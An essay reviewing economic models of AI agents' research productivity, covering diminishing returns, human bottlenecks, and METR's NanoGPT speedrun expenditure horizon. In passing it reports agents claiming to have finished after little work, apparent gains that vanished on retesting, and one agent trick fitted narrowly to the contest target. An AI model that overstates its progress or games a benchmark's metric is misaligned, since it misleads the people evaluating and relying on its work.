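One prediction is that doubling the number of agents does not double the amount of human work they can replace. In the example, spending another $220,000 on the same agent raises the share of improvements found from 44 to only 49 percent. People would charge about $590,000 to do the work of the first run and about $680,000 to do the work of both. The second run adds little because both copies can reach the same improvements. Two different AI models could do better if each found improvements the other missed.

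An agent's measured ability also depends on who worked on the problem before it. If only people have worked on the program, $220,000 of agent time removes 44 percent of the remaining room for improvement, however much the people spent. If the same agent has already had one such run, a second removes only 9 percent. Evaluators will therefore tend to underestimate agents they test on a public contest that other agents have already entered. Earlier work by people may also lead to underestimates. The calculation assumes that people find easy and hard improvements at the same rate, but if they find the easy ones first, a heavily studied problem will have little left for an agent to find.

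The apple-picking model also predicts that each generation of agents gives a one-time jump in progress. Agents clear what they can reach, and people then carry on at their old rate. If one generation has found everything in the half it can reach and the next can reach 75 percent, the new agents can halve what remains before they stop too. Economists usually assume instead that AI permanently raises the rate of progress, either by making researchers more productive or by replacing them. Cunningham and Shetty still expect overall progress to look smooth, because developers release models and improve harnesses often.

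*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* makes a similar prediction with a different argument. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each cost $50 million, and AI can improve only the second. Cutting the cost of the second process by 90% reduces the total from $100 million to $55 million, and making it free reduces the total only to $50 million. Progress speeds up and then stalls, unless AI also begins to improve the first process.

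In AI research, each jump could help cause the next, because better algorithms produce better agents. If a 10-point increase in reach yields enough improvements to raise the next generation's reach by 12 points, progress can sustain itself without people, but if the next increase is only 8 points, each jump is smaller than the last. The outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond the current agents' reach.

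### How a small spend can hide a large value

Cunningham (2026), in *Expenditure on Agents*, argues that what a company spends on agents is a poor guide to what they contribute. Let V = f(E) be the value a company gets from spending E on agents. The company does best where V − E is largest, which is the point at which the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar, so f′(E) = 1. The elasticity of value with respect to spending is f′(E) · E/V. At the best level of spending, this becomes

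elasticity = E/V

The ratio of expenditure to value therefore equals the elasticity. If the elasticity is 0.1 for agents and 0.5 for people, the company gets $10 of value per dollar from agents and $2 per dollar from people. Suppose its best plan is to spend $1 million on agents and $10 million on people. Agents then take 9 percent of the budget but produce a third of the value, $10 million of $30 million. The company spends little on agents because the first dollars are very productive but spending more would add almost nothing.

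Spending shares are still useful for estimating the effect of small changes. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* measures growth in research effort by weighting the growth of each input by its share of spending. If agents account for 9 percent of spending, 10 percent more agent labour adds about 0.9 percent to total effort. This calculation does not show how much the company would lose if it stopped using agents altogether.

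Cunningham's result assumes that the value from agents and the value from people add up. In the apple-picking model they overlap, because people can also find the easy improvements. Suppose all the improvements in the earlier example are worth $10 million in total. The best plan is then to spend $220,000 on agents and about $1.7 million on people. The elasticity for agents is 0.27, so their work adds about $800,000 if spending on people stays the same. But a company without agents could pay people about $590,000 to find the same improvements. How far the value of agents exceeds a small spend on them therefore depends on what people would otherwise have done.

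Cunningham also claims that agents have a lower elasticity than people at every level of spending, and considers this more useful than the claim of a ceiling because it is easier to test. METR's experiment with NanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model quickly, and RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, both bear on it. But a low elasticity does not prove that agents have a ceiling. In the apple-picking model, the elasticity of agents working alone is

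rA·xA / (e^(rA·xA) − 1)

L does not appear in this formula, so an agent that could find every improvement would have the same elasticity as one that could find only half, if both searched at the same rate. Evidence for a ceiling has to show that agents stop making progress while people can still find more improvements.

### Agents and people working together

Cunningham and Shetty acknowledge that the apple-picking model leaves out the help agents give people. In the $10 million example, people spend about $1.7 million after the agents have finished. If agents also made them 25 percent more productive, the same work would cost about $1.4 million, a saving of about $340,000. That is nearly as much as the agents saved by working alone. This saving grows with the size of the project, and progress speeds up for as long as people use the agents. Cunningham and Shetty expect replacing people to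 matter more than assisting them in the long run, but they are unsure which matters more now.

The model also assumes that people's discoveries do not create new work for agents. In practice, a researcher who invents a new training method gives agents new numerical settings to tune. The company would then need agents throughout the project, not only at the beginning, and hiring another researcher would raise the return on agents. People and agents would be partly complements, whereas in the basic model they are only substitutes. Cunningham and Shetty mention this effect as another reason to expect smooth progress but leave it out of their equations.

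### How fixed is an agent's reach?

The most important assumption is that L stays fixed for a given agent. *Long-Horizon Autonomous Architecture Research with a Language-Model Agent* (2026) describes an agent that tried to improve an image classifier. Its first successful idea produced about four-fifths of the total gain of 27 percentage points. Later, only 6 of 29 consecutive ideas worked, adding an average of 0.17 points each. The agent got past this apparent ceiling once it could search the research literature, so in this case how far it could get depended on its tools as well as its model. This is compatible with Cunningham and Shetty's view that an agent at its limit needs either a stronger model or a better harness.

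The improvements an agent misses may be impossible for it to find, or they may just take longer. Suppose there are four equal groups of improvements, which an agent finds at rates of 10, 1, 0.1 and 0.01. Each tenfold increase in budget then lets the agent find roughly one more group, so output rises along a curve close to AISI's log-linear one. An evaluator who stopped after the first group would see an apparent ceiling at 25 percent of the possible improvement. At small budgets, the same results can therefore fit both Cunningham and Shetty's model and the view that output keeps rising with compute.

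AI-found proofs from late 2026 show that agents can solve mathematical problems that are far from easy. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI announced that an internal system had proved that the equations describing fluid motion can break down in finite time, a question that had been open for about 90 years. Agents found the proof about 88 hours after the first of them started, according to OpenAI's account, which Willison quotes in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). Conover's *AI may have solved one of math’s biggest puzzles, raising controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI used thousands of agents.

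In November, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language for proofs that a computer can check (Williams 2026, *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*).

One objection is that AI companies announce whichever famous problems suit their models. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a reply from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky that people had named this problem as a milestone for decades. That answers the charge of choosing a problem after the fact, but it does not give a value for L, which is a share and so can't be estimated without counting failures as well as successes. OpenAI's agents tried all the open Millennium Prize problems and a few others, and OpenAI announced a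 proof of one. The Riemann hypothesis, which was also on that list, remained open for another two months. On *FrontierMath Erdős*, with its much smaller budget, GPT-6 Astra failed on almost every problem.

It is also unclear how much credit belongs to agents alone. Alpöge is an expert who worked with Claude, and he had not disclosed how much computing power the proof took, as Grey Enlightenment's *You couldn't have proved the Riemann hypothesis on a $200/month Claude/GPT plan* (2026) points out. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that others had solved two Millennium problems. By then, Alpöge and the mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had spent almost a year on related work, with extensive help from AI. Both proofs are better evidence of what people and agents can do together than of L, which describes agents working alone.

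These proofs are consistent with the apple-picking model, in which each generation can reach further than the last. OpenAI said it decided to try the problems partly because its internal model's performance had jumped. But the apple-picking model is hard to refute if L can be raised by any amount after the fact. A fairer test would run one agent on a fixed list of problems at several budgets. If the agent kept solving new problems as its budget rose from $300 to $30,000 and then $3 million, a fixed L would describe it badly.

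How far agents can get probably also varies between fields. Cunningham and Shetty expect agents to do well at improving prompts and harnesses, where testing an idea is cheap, and worse at improving the initial training of large models, where testing is slow and expensive. Cunningham and Rush (2026), in *How much has discovery accelerated?*, compared public records of discoveries up to August 2026. Reported security flaws in cURL, a widely used program for transferring data, rose from 9 in all of 2025 to 36 by late June 2026. Of the 15 marked as found by AI, 12 were low severity, compared with 10 of the other 21. The chess program Stockfish kept improving at its usual pace. These differences may reflect how much people spent on agents in each field, or how much companies kept secret, as well as what agents could do.

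Evidence of this kind goes out of date quickly. In August, Cunningham and Rush listed six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as open. By the end of November, AI had helped settle two of them, Navier–Stokes and the Riemann hypothesis. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) recommends repeating, with each new model, any test that shows a limit to agents' abilities.

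## The view that the scarcest input sets the output

In the apple-picking model, agents and people search the same stock of improvements, so each can do some of the other's work. On a third view, agents and people mostly do different parts of a job, and the job needs every part. An agent that writes code ten times faster is of little use to a team that still needs a week to decide what to build and another week to test it. More compute then raises output only until human judgement, experiments or some other input runs short.

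### A formula for substitution

Economists often describe this situation with a production function that has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = A · [a·K^r + (1 − a)·H^r]^(1/r)

K is compute, H is human time, a is the weight on compute, and A is the level of technology. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1/(1 − r). When σ is above 1, the inputs replace each other fairly easily. When it is below 1, a shortage of either input limits what the other can add. When σ is 1, r is zero and the formula becomes Y = A · K^a · H^(1−a).

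Suppose a is 0.5 and output, compute and human time all start at 1. The table shows output as compute rises and human time stays the same.

| Compute | Output at σ = 0.5 | Output at σ = 1 | Output at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 1.98 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.00 | 32 | 266 |

In the first column of results r is −1, so output with ten times the compute is 1/(0.5/10 + 0.5), or 1.8. Adding compute alone cannot raise output above 2, but adding human time can. The effect of human time also grows with compute, so doubling it raises output by 33 percent when compute is 1 and by 83 percent when compute is 10.

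### Bottlenecks in research

*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) applies the same kind of formula to research, with many tasks instead of two inputs. Machines can do some of the tasks, people can do all of them, and a laboratory divides a fixed budget to make progress as fast as possible. In Jones's main example, r is −1 and machines account for a third of spending, roughly the non-labour share of research budgets in the US and other rich countries.

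If machines became infinitely good at the tasks they already do, research would go only 2.25 times as fast. With r at −1, the time needed for a unit of progress is the sum of the times for each task, and machine tasks take a third of it. Removing that third makes progress 1.5 times as fast. The laboratory can then spend the third of its budget that went to machines on people, which makes progress another 1.5 times as fast. A tenfold improvement in the machines would speed up research by a factor of about 1.7. These figures are probably too high for AI, because much of the machine budget pays for microscopes, buildings and materials. If AI does only half of the machine tasks, making it infinitely good would speed up research by 44 percent.

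Taking over tasks from people matters far more. Infinitely good machines would make progress 4 times as fast if they took over a quarter of the human tasks, 9 times as fast with half, and 225 times as fast with 90 percent.

The value of r is therefore crucial, but the evidence for −1 is indirect. It comes from an earlier study of hundreds of scientific and technological fields, which compared teams made up of different people. How co-authors combine may be a poor guide to how people combine with agents. Jones also points out that a computer can do regression algebra in a minute that would take an economist a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not sped up to match. That is good evidence against easy substitution when a tool does one task, but today's agents attempt many more.

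Jones expects AI's effect to differ greatly between fields. Very capable AI could speed up progress enormously where thinking is nearly all the work, as in pure mathematics or software design, but experiments would limit the speedup in drug development or particle physics. The AI-found proofs of 2026 fit this prediction, so they are weak evidence that agents will speed up laboratory science as much.

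### Decisions that are new to the agent

Human judgement is the scarce input for the researcher Jacky Liang. Liang (2026), in *The Novelty Bottleneck*, treats a task as a series of E decisions. A share ν of them are new to the agent: it cannot reliably predict what the person wants, so the person has to specify it. The person also checks the output, corrects mistakes and divides the work into pieces that an agent can handle. If each of these costs a constant amount per decision, total human effort is

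H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) · E

where c_v, c_c and c_d are the costs per decision of checking, correcting and dividing the work. A task twice as long then takes twice the human effort. A better agent reduces the sum in brackets, but effort stays proportional to the length of the task unless the whole sum is zero. An agent that faces no new decisions still leaves the person with work in proportion to the task if someone has to check what it did.

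In one of Liang's simulations, 30 percent of the decisions are new. An ordinary agent leaves the person with 0.84 units of effort per decision, where one unit is the effort of specifying a new decision. A more capable agent reduces this to 0.36 units. Specification accounts for 0.30 of those, so even a perfectly accurate agent could save little more. When 80 percent of the decisions are new, the ordinary agent leaves 1.99 units. Liang uses this kind of result to explain a 2025 trial in which AI slowed experienced programmers down. The results follow from the parameters chosen for the simulations, and Liang did not measure the share of new decisions (ν) in real work.

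The model has the same structure as Amdahl's law, a rule from 1967 about running a program on many processors. If a share p of the program can run in parallel and the rest has to run in sequence, N processors make it faster by a factor of

S = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/N)

In Liang's version, the processors are agents and ν replaces 1 − p. When ν is 0.1, ten agents finish a task 5.3 times as fast as one agent, and a hundred finish it 9.2 times as fast. Adding more agents never raises the speedup above 10 times. When ν is 0.5, ten agents finish 1.8 times as fast, which matches the table above because Amdahl's law is the constant-elasticity formula with σ at 0.5.

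The usual answer to Amdahl's law is that people use faster machines to take on bigger jobs. Similarly, a company with better agents can give them a larger amount of routine work, which increases its output even if its hardest projects take as long as before.

People also have to coordinate with each other. In another of Liang's calculations, agents cut the human work in a project of 5,000 decisions by 90 percent, but the project finishes only 45 percent sooner. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18, because each person now produces more for the others to integrate.

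Liang acknowledges that the model mostly assumes the proportional relationship instead of deriving it. The model treats decisions as independent, although one early choice, such as which database to use, can settle hundreds of later ones. It also assumes that the agent learns nothing during the task. An agent that always needed help with a tenth of its decisions would need 100 answers from a person for a task of 1,000 decisions and 1,000 for a task of 10,000. If instead its chance of needing help with decision number t fell as 1/t, it would need only about 7 and 10. In March 2026 Liang knew of no agent that learned this way, but considered such learning the most likely way for the model to fail.

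A stronger claim is that adding agents cannot speed up new insights because each insight builds on the last. This already looks doubtful in mathematics, given how quickly OpenAI's agents found the Navier–Stokes proof. Liang did allow an exception for results that a computer can check.

### When a larger AI makes the pair worse

A person who has to review every output before knowing whether it is right must decide how much of their time each review deserves. Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, model a person with C hours to divide among projects. Each project takes t₀ hours to set up. The AI then gets it right with probability 1 − e^(−αs), where s is the AI's scale and α measures how much scale helps with this kind of work. The person reviews the output for t hours, and corrects a wrong one with probability 1 − e^(−t). A project fails only if both of them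 fail, so the expected number of successful projects is

R = (1 − e^(−αs − t)) · C/(t + t₀)

More review makes each project likelier to succeed but leaves time for fewer projects. Setting the derivative with respect to t to zero gives the best amount of review:

t + t₀ + 1 = e^(αs + t)

As the AI grows, the best review time t falls. It reaches zero when αs = ln(1 + t₀), and beyond that point the person does best by setting up projects without reviewing them.

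A larger AI changes output in two ways:

dR/ds = ∂R/∂s + (∂R/∂t) · (dt/ds)

The first term is the gain from fewer AI mistakes, and it is always positive. The second is the effect of the person reviewing less. Someone who judges the AI accurately has already chosen the best t, so ∂R/∂t is zero and only the first term remains. The second term is also zero if t has already fallen to zero, because t cannot fall further. A larger AI therefore always helps a person who judges it accurately.

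Now suppose the person believes that the scaling factor is α̂ when it is really α. A person who overestimates the AI reviews too little, so ∂R/∂t is positive, and a larger AI makes them review even less. The second term becomes a loss. Substituting the person's choice of t into the derivative shows that, as long as they still do some review, a larger AI helps only if

(T/(T + 1))² > (α̂/α) · (1 − e^(−(α̂ − α)s))

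where T is t + t₀. The right-hand side is negative for a person who underestimates the AI, so a larger one still helps them. For a person who overestimates it, the right-hand side rises with scale and the left-hand side falls, so the gain can turn into a loss.

The next table gives the expected number of successful projects for a person with 40 hours and a set-up time of one hour. The person who overestimates α thinks it is 2.41 times its true value, and the person who underestimates α thinks it is half its true value.

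| AI's success rate alone | Accurate belief | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 12.7 | 12.7 | 12.7 |
| 10% | 13.4 | 13.2 | 13.4 |
| 25% | 14.8 | 10.0 | 14.6 |
| 50% | 20.0 | 20.0 | 18.1 |

When the AI is right 25 percent of the time, the person who overestimates it believes it is right half the time, stops reviewing, and completes fewer projects than they would without AI. Once the AI is right half the time, skipping review is the best policy and the loss disappears. In this example, a larger AI never reduces output if the person overestimates α by less than about 40 percent.

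Each extra project uses compute that the employer pays for, so the employer wants more review and fewer projects than the worker does. A worker who slightly underestimates the AI can therefore be more profitable for the employer than one who judges it accurately.

Qi and Wang's result is more a warning about misplaced trust than an argument that compute has little value. Human time still limits output, since even a perfect AI could not raise it above 40 projects when each takes the person an hour to set up. The model has no data behind it, and it assumes that the AI's mistakes are equally easy to correct at every scale. If a larger AI's mistakes are harder to spot, review is less effective and the gains from scale are smaller. A reliable automatic check would have the opposite effect, because the person would only need to review the outputs that failed it.

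### Two estimates from AI companies

How easily one input replaces another in practice is an empirical question, and one attempt to answer it for AI research produced two opposite results. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. A company that minimises its costs uses more of an input when its relative price falls, and σ determines how much more:

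ln(K/H) = σ · ln(w/c) + constant

Here K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is the wage and c is the price of compute. If compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to labour, compute per employee rises tenfold when σ is 1 and does not change when σ is 0.

The first estimate of σ is 2.58, which would make compute and labour strong substitutes. The second is −0.10. The formula does not allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that the companies cannot replace one input with the other at all.

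The estimates disagree because they define compute differently. The first counts raw calculations, which became much cheaper relative to wages. The companies bought so many more calculations that labour's share of spending fell, as it does when inputs are substitutes. The second counts experiments at nearly the scale of the company's latest models, and calculates their number by dividing research compute by training compute. The models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even though calculations became cheaper. Labour's share still fell, which suggests that the companies could not replace the more expensive experiments with researchers' time.

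Raw calculations are the better measure if researchers can keep learning from experiments of a fixed size, while the second definition is better if experiments have to grow with the models. Whitfill and Wu point out that if the first equation were correct, adding training compute to it should not have changed the estimate, but the estimate changed completely.

But the second estimate uses weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had one report of OpenAI's ratio of research to training compute, one to three in 2024, and applied it to every company and year. They therefore assumed that the number of frontier experiments a company could run never changed, although this was one of the two inputs they wanted to measure the effect of. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites another estimate for OpenAI in 2024, in which only 10 percent of research and development compute went to final training runs,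 which implies a ratio of nine to one. An error of the same size in every year would not affect σ, but a ratio that changed over time could distort it badly. The later paper, which Whitfill and Wu co-wrote, calls their earlier findings inconclusive.

Both estimates use data on human labour, so they are relevant to agents only if agents do the same work as researchers.

He and colleagues avoid the question by choosing a formula that fixes the answer. Apart from a term for random variation, their production function is

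Y = A · [δK^ρ + (1 − δ)M^ρ]^(θ/ρ) · L^β

where K, M and L are again hardware, tokens and human labour. Hardware and tokens can be substitutes or complements, depending on ρ. But labour multiplies everything else, which sets the elasticity between people and the machine inputs at exactly 1. Doubling both hardware and tokens multiplies output by 2^θ however little time people spend, so human time can never become a bottleneck. The formula also gives an output of zero when people spend no time at all, which cannot be right for an agent that works alone. He and colleagues use it to organise a survey of other research, and present it without estimates of ρ, θ or β.

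### A bottleneck that moves

The main reply to this view is that the share of work needing people shrinks as models improve. Liang accepts this and thinks the speed at which ν falls matters more than the proportional relationship.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* builds the reply into a model of AI research. If only people can do a share h of the tasks, then L researchers can produce no more than

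L · h^(−1/(1 − σ))

however much AI labour they have. With σ at 0.61, halving h raises this ceiling almost sixfold. The paper infers how fast h is falling from time horizons, on the assumption that agents can do every task shorter than their horizon. From the lengths of 96 METR tasks that people had completed under timing, it estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60 percent of the work that still needs people. That would raise the ceiling about tenfold with each doubling.

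The estimate is fragile because the share automated could plausibly be anywhere from about 30 to 73 percent, and the value of σ comes from a model of the whole economy. METR's tasks may also have a different mix of lengths from real research, and when an agent succeeds at half the tasks of a given length, someone still has to find the ones it failed. Even if the ceiling on output rises, output approaches it only if AI labour becomes abundant too.

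Liang's arithmetic on reliability supports the reply more than Liang suggests. Suppose a person checks an agent's work often enough to keep the chance of no errors between checks at 80 percent or more. An agent that gets 90 percent of steps right needs a check every 2 steps, one that gets 99 percent right every 22 steps, and one that gets 99.9 percent right every 223. Liang argues that progress will be slow because each extra nine of reliability takes about as much engineering as the last. But if that same amount of engineering cuts the number of checks about tenfold each time, the work left for people falls quickly.

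New tools can also create new work for people. Jones cites particle physics, where computers took over enormous calculations but people still do a large share of the important tasks. The share of work that needs people could therefore stay the same even if agents learned to do every task that exists today.

Researchers would have to vary compute and human time independently, and repeat the experiment with each new model, to tell whether a bottleneck is fixed or moving. They could give an agent one hour of a person's help and raise its compute until output stopped rising, then do the same with two hours. If the plateau rose with the extra hour, human time was the bottleneck. A higher plateau with a newer model and the same amount of help would point to a moving bottleneck, and an unchanged plateau would point to a fixed one. In the constant-elasticity formula with σ at 0.5, the plateau is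 proportional to 1/(1 − a), where 1 − a is the weight on human time, so a plateau twice as high would mean that this weight had halved, if nothing else changed. The test projects would also have to include kinds of work that people took on after the older model came out, or the experiment would miss the tasks that automation creates.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* proposes a similar experiment for AI companies, which would give research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. It would be cheaper to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, but doubling is probably too small a change to estimate σ this way. With a at 0.5, doubling one input raises output by 33 percent when σ is 0.5, 41 percent when it is 1 and 46 percent when it is 2, and few managers could tell these apart. Asking about ten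 times the compute would separate the answers much better.

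## Do agents' returns fall faster than people's?

An agent's output can keep rising with its budget, as the first view holds, and still fall behind a person's, as the second predicts. Whether it does depends on how quickly each one's returns diminish. To compare them, researchers have to give people and agents the same problem over a wide range of budgets, which they have rarely done, partly because skilled people's time is expensive.

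### The first comparison

METR built RE-Bench in 2024 from seven AI research tasks, such as speeding up GPU code and fine-tuning a model to answer questions. AI CERTs, a training company, reports that experts made 71 eight-hour attempts with the same GPU hours and scoring rules as the agents. METR tested two models, OpenAI's o1-preview and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, in two harnesses.

Stanford HAI's *Technical Performance* (2025) reports that the best agents scored four times as high as human experts when given two hours per task. The experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. The experts' score relative to the agents' rose eightfold as the time rose 16-fold, so their average elasticity of score with respect to time was about 0.75 higher than the agents' (ln 8 / ln 16).

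The true difference was probably smaller than the measured one. An expert who spends the first two hours reading code scores low at that point, which makes later progress look steep. No expert worked for 32 hours, and the 32-hour score combines several eight-hour attempts, so it includes the benefit of choosing the best of several people's work.

### Putting a price on human progress

METR's expenditure horizon replaces hours with money. If s_A(x) and s_H(x) are the scores that an agent and a person reach by spending x dollars, then

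expenditure horizon = the largest x at which s_A(x) ≥ s_H(x)

In July 2026, Cunningham, Shetty and colleagues at METR estimated this horizon for the NanoGPT speedrun, in which contestants train a small language model to a fixed level of accuracy as fast as they can on eight GPUs. Contestants set 82 records between May 2024 and April 2026, cutting the training time from about 45 minutes to under 2. Some of their methods are useful outside the contest. For example, large models such as Kimi K2 use Muon, a training method from the speedrun (METR 2026).

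Nobody had recorded how long the contestants worked, so METR interviewed two of the most prolific. They estimated that six of their records took 142 hours and produced a total speedup of 9.8 percent, which is about 14 hours per 1 percent. METR also had a language model, Opus 4.6, estimate the effort behind every record from the code and discussions. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1 percent, but they were too low on the six records from the interviews. Correcting for this raised the average to about 16 hours. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400 per 1 percent, which METR rounds to $2,500.

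The price of a 1 percent speedup stayed about the same while training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5, so METR draws human progress as a straight line. It doubts the line would stay straight over a wider range. Before January 2025, the same speedup cost only about $200, because contestants were mostly adopting techniques that other researchers had already developed.

The $2,500 could easily be too low. One contestant reported spending about 500 hours thinking and talking about ideas, on top of the time spent on 18 individual records, or about 28 more hours per record. Adding 28 hours to each of the six records from the interviews would raise the price to about $4,700. Leaving out the contestants' computing costs matters much less, because the two interviewees each spent $3,000 to $4,000 on GPUs across all their records, which together is less than a tenth of the value of their time.

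### What the agents achieved

METR gave six models one run each, with up to $10,000 for tokens and GPU time over five days. The models started from record 78, set in March 2026 with a time of 85.56 seconds. Each agent had 32 GPUs for its experiments, and the harness prompted it to continue because agents often report that they have finished after doing very little work.

Afterwards METR reran each apparent improvement at least 40 times, because training times vary by chance and the fastest of many attempts may just be lucky. GPT-5.5 tried about 650 variants. If all of them had been equally good and the agent had timed each one once, the fastest would typically have looked about three standard deviations faster than it really was.

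The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements. The other four models had expenditure horizons between $600 and $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a real speedup of about 1 percent and a horizon of $2,300, and Opus 4.8 achieved about 1.5 percent and $3,300. At METR's price, $10,000 of human work would have produced a 4 percent speedup.

Experiments accounted for 70 to 90 percent of the cost of most runs, and METR thinks a better harness would waste fewer of them. Those savings alone would hardly change an agent's horizon, which can't exceed what people would charge to make the same total improvement. For Opus 4.8 that limit is about $3,750, so reaching the same speedup for almost nothing would raise its horizon by only $450. A much longer horizon would require a larger speedup. Cheaper experiments might also help with that by letting the agent try more ideas.

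The speedrun's maintainer would accept about 70 percent of the two best agents' ideas, but those ideas account for only roughly 60 percent of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50 percent of GPT-5.5's. The maintainer liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading data, which the agent found by studying its training logs. The maintainer rejected an idea that stopped updating part of the network just before the model reached the target accuracy, a trick too closely fitted to the contest's target.

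The human price comes only from records that the maintainer accepted, so a fair comparison would also count only accepted agent work. That reduces the speedups to about 0.9 percent for Opus 4.8 and 0.5 percent for GPT-5.5, and the horizons to at most $2,250 and $1,250.

### How much depends on the human price

METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher price for human progress. Dividing each horizon by the price gives the speedup at which the human and agent curves cross, shown in brackets.

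| Model | $1,000 per 1% | $2,500 per 1% | $10,000 per 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | $120 (0.12%) | $3,300 (1.32%) | $14,400 (1.44%) |
| GPT-5.5 | $160 (0.16%) | $2,300 (0.92%) | $9,400 (0.94%) |

A tenfold change in the price of human work changes Opus 4.8's horizon 120-fold. METR argues that the speedup at the crossing should be more stable than the horizon. That is true between the middle and right columns, but Opus 4.8's speedup rises elevenfold between the left and middle columns. The two models are also in the opposite order in the left column.

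The same figures suggest, roughly, that agents' returns fall faster than people's. Between $160 and $2,300, GPT-5.5's speedup grew with an average elasticity of 0.66. Between $2,300 and $9,400, the elasticity was about 0.02, so quadrupling the budget barely increased the speedup. Opus 4.8 shows a similar drop, from 0.72 to 0.06, although its last point lies beyond the $10,000 limit and must rest on an assumption of little or no further progress. METR's straight line for people has an elasticity of 1 throughout.

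In this experiment, agents' returns fell much faster than people's. But the human line averages the work of many contributors over more than a year, during which they could read new papers and learn from one another's records. Each agent worked for a few days from one starting point. Some contestants probably also had help from AI, in which case the human line partly reflects the work of people and agents together.

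The starting point also affected the result. Record 78 already included some improvements by agents, which probably left less for the next agents to find. METR had tried starting from a much older record, but discarded those runs because Opus 4.7 had memorized later improvements during training. None of the models showed knowledge of records after number 78.

### Reducing two curves to one number

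The expenditure horizon is one of several ways to summarise a human curve and an agent curve, and these summaries can give very different impressions of the same agent. Suppose a person scores x points after spending x thousand dollars, and an agent scores 2√x for the same spending. The agent's elasticity is 0.5 and the person's is 1.

| Measure | Result in this example | When it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
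| Score at fixed spending | At $1,000, agent 2 and person 1; at $9,000, agent 6 and person 9 | The ranking changes with the budget |
| Spending at fixed score | For 2 points, agent $1,000 and person $2,000 | The agent never reaches the chosen score |
| Expenditure horizon | $4,000 | The curves never cross, or are nearly parallel |
| Cost saving | $1,000 | The agent's marginal return never falls below the person's |

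The cost saving is the most that a buyer can save by using the agent first and then switching to people:

cost saving = the largest value of s_H⁻¹(s_A(x)) − x

Here s_H⁻¹ gives the amount a person would have to spend to reach the agent's score. In the example, the formula becomes 2√x − x, which is largest when x is 1. The buyer therefore saves the most by spending $1,000 on the agent, which does $2,000 worth of human work. Spending $4,000, the expenditure horizon, would save nothing because people could do the same work for that amount. METR considers the saving closer to an agent's economic value, but finds the horizon easier to explain and estimate.

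The horizon is very sensitive to the price of human work when the two curves have similar slopes. If people's score rises in proportion to spending and the agent's elasticity is a, multiplying that price by m multiplies the horizon by m^(1/(1 − a)). Doubling the price doubles the horizon when a is close to 0, quadruples it when a is 0.5, and multiplies it by about 1,000 when a is 0.9. This explains the large jump between the first two columns of METR's results, where the agents' curves were still steep.

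A score at a fixed budget can be misleading even in comparisons between agents. *ScienceIDE* (2026) tested 15 agents on scientific programming tasks for up to an hour. After ten minutes, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had solved 49.6 percent and Anthropic's Fable 25.9 percent, but Fable took the lead at about 31 minutes. Between 20 and 60 minutes, Astra gained 2 points, Fable 11.8 and Qwen3.8 Max 30.2. Agents' returns therefore fall at very different speeds, and whether Astra or Fable ranks higher depends on when the test stops.

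METR describes cost-of-pass, a measure that Erol and colleagues proposed in 2025, for tasks that an agent either passes or fails. It is the cost of one attempt divided by the probability of success, much like Irregular's cost per success. On *ScienceIDE*'s leaderboard, Astra solved 63.1 percent of tasks at $3.56 per attempt, and Fable solved 67.1 percent at $7.90. Their costs-of-pass are $5.64 and $11.77, so Astra looks about twice as good on this measure despite its lower score.

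Those averages are a safe guide only if every task has a similar chance of success. If an agent always solves the same 63 percent of tasks and never the others, its cost-of-pass on the others is infinite, and a buyer who keeps retrying them wastes money. Erol and colleagues partly deal with impossible tasks by choosing the cheapest model or human expert for each problem, which gives a finite cost for any problem a person can solve. Cost-of-pass also assumes that someone can recognise a correct answer for free.

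Several of these measures stop working once agents beat people at every budget. Suppose a better agent scores x + 2√x in the example above. The curves never cross at a positive budget, so the expenditure horizon is infinite, and the cost saving keeps growing with spending. Evaluators could still report how many times more a person costs for the same score, which is 3 times at 3 points and 2 times at 8. Cost-of-pass would also still work, but it would no longer depend on the human expert's price. METR points out that if agents beat people at every budget across the whole of frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

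### The cost of an hour's work

A related dispute is whether longer time horizons are becoming too expensive to use. Toby Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* (2025) defines an agent's hourly cost as the cost of completing a task at the agent's 50 percent time horizon, divided by that horizon. An agent that spends $20 on a task that would take a person two hours therefore costs $10 an hour, however quickly it finishes.

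METR published a chart of how several models' horizons rose with the amount they could spend on a task, and Ord marked two points on each curve. At the "sweet spot", the hourly cost is lowest and the horizon's elasticity with respect to spending is 1. At the "saturation point", the elasticity has fallen to 0.1.

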